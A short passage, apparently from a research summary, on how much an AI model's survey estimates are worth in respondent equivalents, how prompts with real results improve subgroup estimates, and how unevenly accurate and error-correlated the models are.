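A model estimate worth 23 respondents adds the equivalent of 23 people to any real sample, if the researcher weights it correctly. The gain is large for a small pilot but negligible for a poll of 2,000. Including real results in the prompt helps much more. For subgroups such as young voters, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were worth 27 members of the group, and 163 once the prompt included the result for the whole population. Simply adding the model's predicted gap between the group and everyone else to the real overall result would have given most of that gain. The model's errors for the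 group and for the population were similar enough to cancel, as a known-answer correction requires.

Even the best model's accuracy was very uneven. It was more accurate than a sample of 23 people on three questions out of four, but the worst tenth of the questions produced half of its squared error. Agreement with another strong model would not have reliably identified those questions, because when the best model was off by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Zerhoudi tried sending human respondents the 20% of country comparisons on which the models disagreed most. Among the remaining comparisons that the data could settle, the share that were wrong fell only from 64% to 55%.
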